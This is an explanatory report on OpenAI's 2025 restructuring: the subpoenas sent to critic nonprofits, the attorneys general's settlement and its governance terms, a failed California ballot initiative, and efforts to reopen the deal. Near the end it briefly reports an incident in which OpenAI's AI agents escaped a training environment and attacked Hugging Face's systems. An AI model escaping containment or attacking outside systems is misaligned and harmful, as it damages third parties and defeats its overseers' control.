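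Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He was particularly troubled by the request about SB 53, which arrived in August 2025 while the legislature was still debating the bill. Kwon denied that the subpoena was about SB 53 and wrote that OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only commented on it. He called the word "all" standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down. American litigation does work this way, but a group with one employee may not have a lawyer to negotiate for it.

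The two also disagreed about how the subpoena arrived. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that OpenAI's law firm had told the company that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were. He thought Kwon's approach might suit a fight between two huge companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, which would run up large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

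Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He said he was speaking personally and believed in OpenAI's commitment to good, but warned against making the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Its questions about Musk's money were reasonable, at least when put to a group that had joined his case. But its demands for everything about SB 53 and OpenAI's structure went far beyond what it needed to find a hidden donor, and would have shown it how its opponents worked and whom they talked to. Some of the groups also received the subpoenas while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to allow the restructuring. Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique"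 and wanted attention to return to that decision.

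## The attorneys general's decision and the ballot measure to reverse it

While OpenAI was looking into who funded its critics, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. Several of those critics had appealed to them, but CANI apparently had not, as no letter or petition from the group to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about the restructuring has become public. The group's first known dealings with his office came in December 2025, about five weeks after he settled with OpenAI, when CANI backed a ballot initiative to reverse the outcome.

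### What the other opponents wanted

The coalition that became EyesOnOpenAI first wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), its members asked him to protect assets worth as much as $157 billion. On 9 April about 60 groups filed a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). By then the figure had risen to $300 billion. Both figures match investors' recent valuations of the whole company, so they are better read as upper limits on the nonprofit's share than as estimates of it.

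According to Nonprofit Quarterly, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to have the charitable assets unrelated to OpenAI's commercial operations valued and moved to an independent nonprofit, whose board would also monitor the business. The Not For Private Gain letter emphasized control of OpenAI more than money, and called for the existing nonprofit to stay in charge of the business.

Musk wanted Bonta to join his lawsuit and had applied for "relator status", which lets a private person bring a case in the attorney general's name. Bonta's office refused in a letter of 14 April, Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office did not see how the suit served the public, and thought Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk had no wish to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure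 stayed in place.

### The revised plan of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this decision to "engagement and prompting" by Kathleen Jennings and Bonta. Much of the December plan remained, including the public benefit corporation and the nonprofit's exchange of its interest for shares. The caps on investors' profits would be removed, along with the nonprofit's claim to all profits above them.

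Investors did not seem alarmed. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete.

OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan to Bonta on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They argued that the coalition was attacking a conversion nobody was planning. Because the nonprofit was keeping control, they said, there was no sale to halt and no need for a valuation based on one. They said the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's stake in the business, which it had received at fair value in 2019 and still held. They compared the arrangement to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

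They also repeated OpenAI's argument that its existing structure discouraged investors, and added that those who did invest had made their funding conditional on changes soon.

Parts of the letter were unfair to the petitioners. The lawyers called it a misconception that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but ending that control was the publicly understood plan when the coalition filed its petition in April.

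The meaning of "control" was a more difficult problem. The lawyers said the nonprofit could appoint the new company's directors, dismiss them at any time and block a sale or a change of mission. But they acknowledged that those directors would also have to weigh shareholders' interests, as in any public benefit corporation.

Not For Private Gain (2025) based its reply to the revised plan on the point that directors appointed by the nonprofit have the same legal duties as directors appointed by investors. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who put profit first because the law seemed to require it, but the replacement would face the same law. Under the old structure, the company's operating agreement put the mission above profit.

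The group also saw a gap in enforcement. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, so they can protect the mission only as far as the board's powers reach. Not For Private Gain asked them to insist on a primary duty to the mission in the new company's certificate of incorporation and a reliable way to enforce that duty.

### The settlement of October 2025

Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. Jennings had opened her review a year earlier and hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. Her published conditions largely match those in the California agreement, which the California Attorney General (2025) released in full. The main terms are:

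- The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares. It can also remove them, though the agreement does not describe that power as exclusive.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
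- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also stay off the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its appointment rights or a move out of California.

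The notice period gives Bonta time to act on a proposed change but not the power to veto it. To stop one, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The agreement also provides for quarterly meetings between his office and senior people at the company.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. It also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold most of the rest. The nonprofit's special shares carry the right to choose the directors, so Microsoft cannot choose them despite its slightly larger stake.

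Not For Private Gain had listed six safeguards in the old structure that it feared OpenAI would lose. The settlement preserved some of them:

| Safeguard in the old structure | Position after the settlement |
|---|---|
| The mission outranks profit | Kept for safety and security only |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Kept for the nonprofit's directors. The company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security |
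| Caps on investors' profits | Gone |
| A majority of independent directors | Kept, although the company's board decides which of its members count as independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Missing from the California agreement |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Kept as a principle, since the company must publish the OpenAI Charter and use it to carry out the mission |

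The California agreement does not define "safety and security". A decision about whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon clearly qualifies. Decisions about who gets access to a very powerful model, or what happens to people whose jobs it replaces, may not, in which case the directors can weigh the mission against profit.

### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

In May, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and signed the Not For Private Gain letters, called the power to hire and fire directors "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had at the time. He was more positive in an interview a week after the settlement. He thought the attorneys general had won real concessions and a written agreement that they could sue over. He judged the result much better than the December 2024 plan but far worse than what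 the public should have had, given what OpenAI promised in 2015.

Whitmer most regretted that the nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were once supposed to end when OpenAI built AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products, including AGI, until 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if AGI is verified, as Fortune (2025) reported.

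Other critics thought the nonprofit had little actual control over the business. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but his quick return arguably supports Weissman's conclusion.

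The best argument for this view is the overlap between the two boards. By October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review apparently by EyesOnOpenAI. The two exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board. The nonprofit's main power is to remove the company's directors, so most of the people voting on a removal could be voting on themselves or on fellow members of the company's board.

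Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing, whereas a fully separate board might depend on what management chose to tell it. The settlement also requires shared directors to take annual training on their duties to the mission, though the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The Safety and Security Committee has the most important power in the settlement, but using it could mean blocking a product worth billions of dollars. Whitmer worried that the committee's four part-time members had no permanent staff and might lack the nerve to do that. The *Report Card* claims that the California agreement requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but the agreement only requires the company to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests.

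### The initiative to reverse the restructuring

CANI made no known public statement about the settlement but soon tried to overturn it. On 1 December 2025 Poornima Ramarao, the mother of Suchir Balaji, filed initiative 25-0032 with the group's backing. A ballot initiative lets voters pass a law without the legislature, so the measure could bypass both Bonta and the lawmakers who had dropped AB 501's nonprofit provisions.

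The first text would have created a Charitable Research Oversight Board inside California's Department of Justice to oversee nonprofits with more than $1 billion in assets whose stated mission was research for the public good. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes a board of seven to nine people, including a Nobel laureate, two professors and up to two former employees of the organisations it would regulate. The board could have reversed any conversion to a for-profit made since 1 January 2024, a date early enough to include OpenAI's restructuring.

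Ramarao replaced this text on 5 January 2026. The official summary and the state's analysis of the new version list no power to undo past conversions. In Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*, the definition of a "conversion" includes a nonprofit that keeps control of a public benefit corporation, which is the structure OpenAI already had. The amended measure would have regulated that structure, and was much stricter than the settlement:

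- At least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors would have to be independent of the company, and only one person could sit on both boards. On an eleven-member board, that means at least nine independent directors.
- The nonprofit could not give up any of its control without a court's approval. The settlement requires only notice to the attorney general.
- "Safety and security" would include protection from job losses, concentrated power and harm to democratic institutions.
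- Members of the public could sue for violations if the state was not already acting, and keep 25 to 50 percent of any penalty.

A new seven-member state agency, the California Charitable Trust Oversight Board, would have enforced all this. The governor and the attorney general would each have appointed two members, and the secretary of state, the controller and the treasurer one each, mainly from a list of at least 30 experts. The board could have investigated, issued subpoenas, imposed fines, and decided what a promise such as benefiting humanity required. AI companies under its authority would also have needed the board's approval before materially expanding what their technology could do, according to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026).

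These powers would have addressed most of the complaints about the settlement, but they created new problems. Seven state appointees would have had a say in the pace of research at OpenAI, while most of its competitors faced no such review. The amended definition of a research charity also had no $1 billion minimum, so it might have covered a much smaller institute that moved substantial assets into a company.

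Under the measure, an organisation could have owed a penalty equal to the full market value of all its assets for some violations, such as breaking an agreement with the attorney general, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026). The office, which advises California's legislature on finances, was unsure whether every provision was constitutional. It expected the measure to cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions. Fees and penalties would generally have covered these costs.

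### Why the initiative failed

Bonta's office issued the official title and summary on 4 February 2026, which allowed the campaign to start collecting the 546,651 valid signatures it needed. The secretary of state advised campaigns aiming for the November ballot to submit their signatures by 17 April. To meet that date, the campaign would need to collect about 7,600 valid signatures a day for 72 days.

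Few campaigns can collect the required signatures with volunteers. California initiative campaigns spent an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. At that rate, Ramarao and CANI needed about $8.2 million. The campaign's website carried an open letter asking for money from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and other "Well Endowed Individuals". A group with Musk's secret backing would have had little reason to ask him for money in public, although the letter doesn't rule out earlier gifts.

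Even if voters had approved the measure, it might not have taken effect. Four days after Ramarao filed it, OpenAI submitted its own initiative on children's use of chatbots, with a clause that would cancel any other AI safety measure on the same ballot that received fewer votes.

The petition failed because the campaign submitted fewer signatures than the law required, according to a notice that a state elections analyst sent to county officials on 14 August 2026 (Hackeling, 2026, *Initiative*). The notice gives no total, so the campaign may have come close or submitted none. CANI has made no known statement about the failure.

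### The attempts to reopen the settlement

Musk's lawsuit had failed by then. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, according to a Sacramento Bee article carried by ArcaMax. The finding ended his case at trial without establishing whether OpenAI had deceived him.

EyesOnOpenAI still thought the trial had produced useful evidence. On 6 May, before the verdict, it asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the nonprofit's governance protected it from conflicts of interest. The Economic Security Project's announcement cited trial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, and also text messages that raised questions about Microsoft's influence over the choice of directors.

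After the verdict, the coalition wrote again, asking Bonta to investigate OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the settlement. The *Report Card* lists Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as personal shareholders in Cerebras.

The agreement Bonta's lawyers wrote can end only if both sides consent, but his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI was already negotiating with Cerebras in October 2025 and did not tell him, he could argue that it had not met this condition, but he would have to show that the omission mattered to a review of the restructuring.

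The valuation request is about whether 26 percent was a fair share. The nonprofit's assets stood at $167 billion in December 2026, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. That could still be less than the nonprofit was owed, particularly since it gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps.

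Bonta had given no known public answer to either request by early December 2026. He had, however, taken OpenAI to court over a security incident that the company disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

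In mid-November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It is unclear whether the suit relies on the safety commitments OpenAI made to Bonta in the 2025 settlement.
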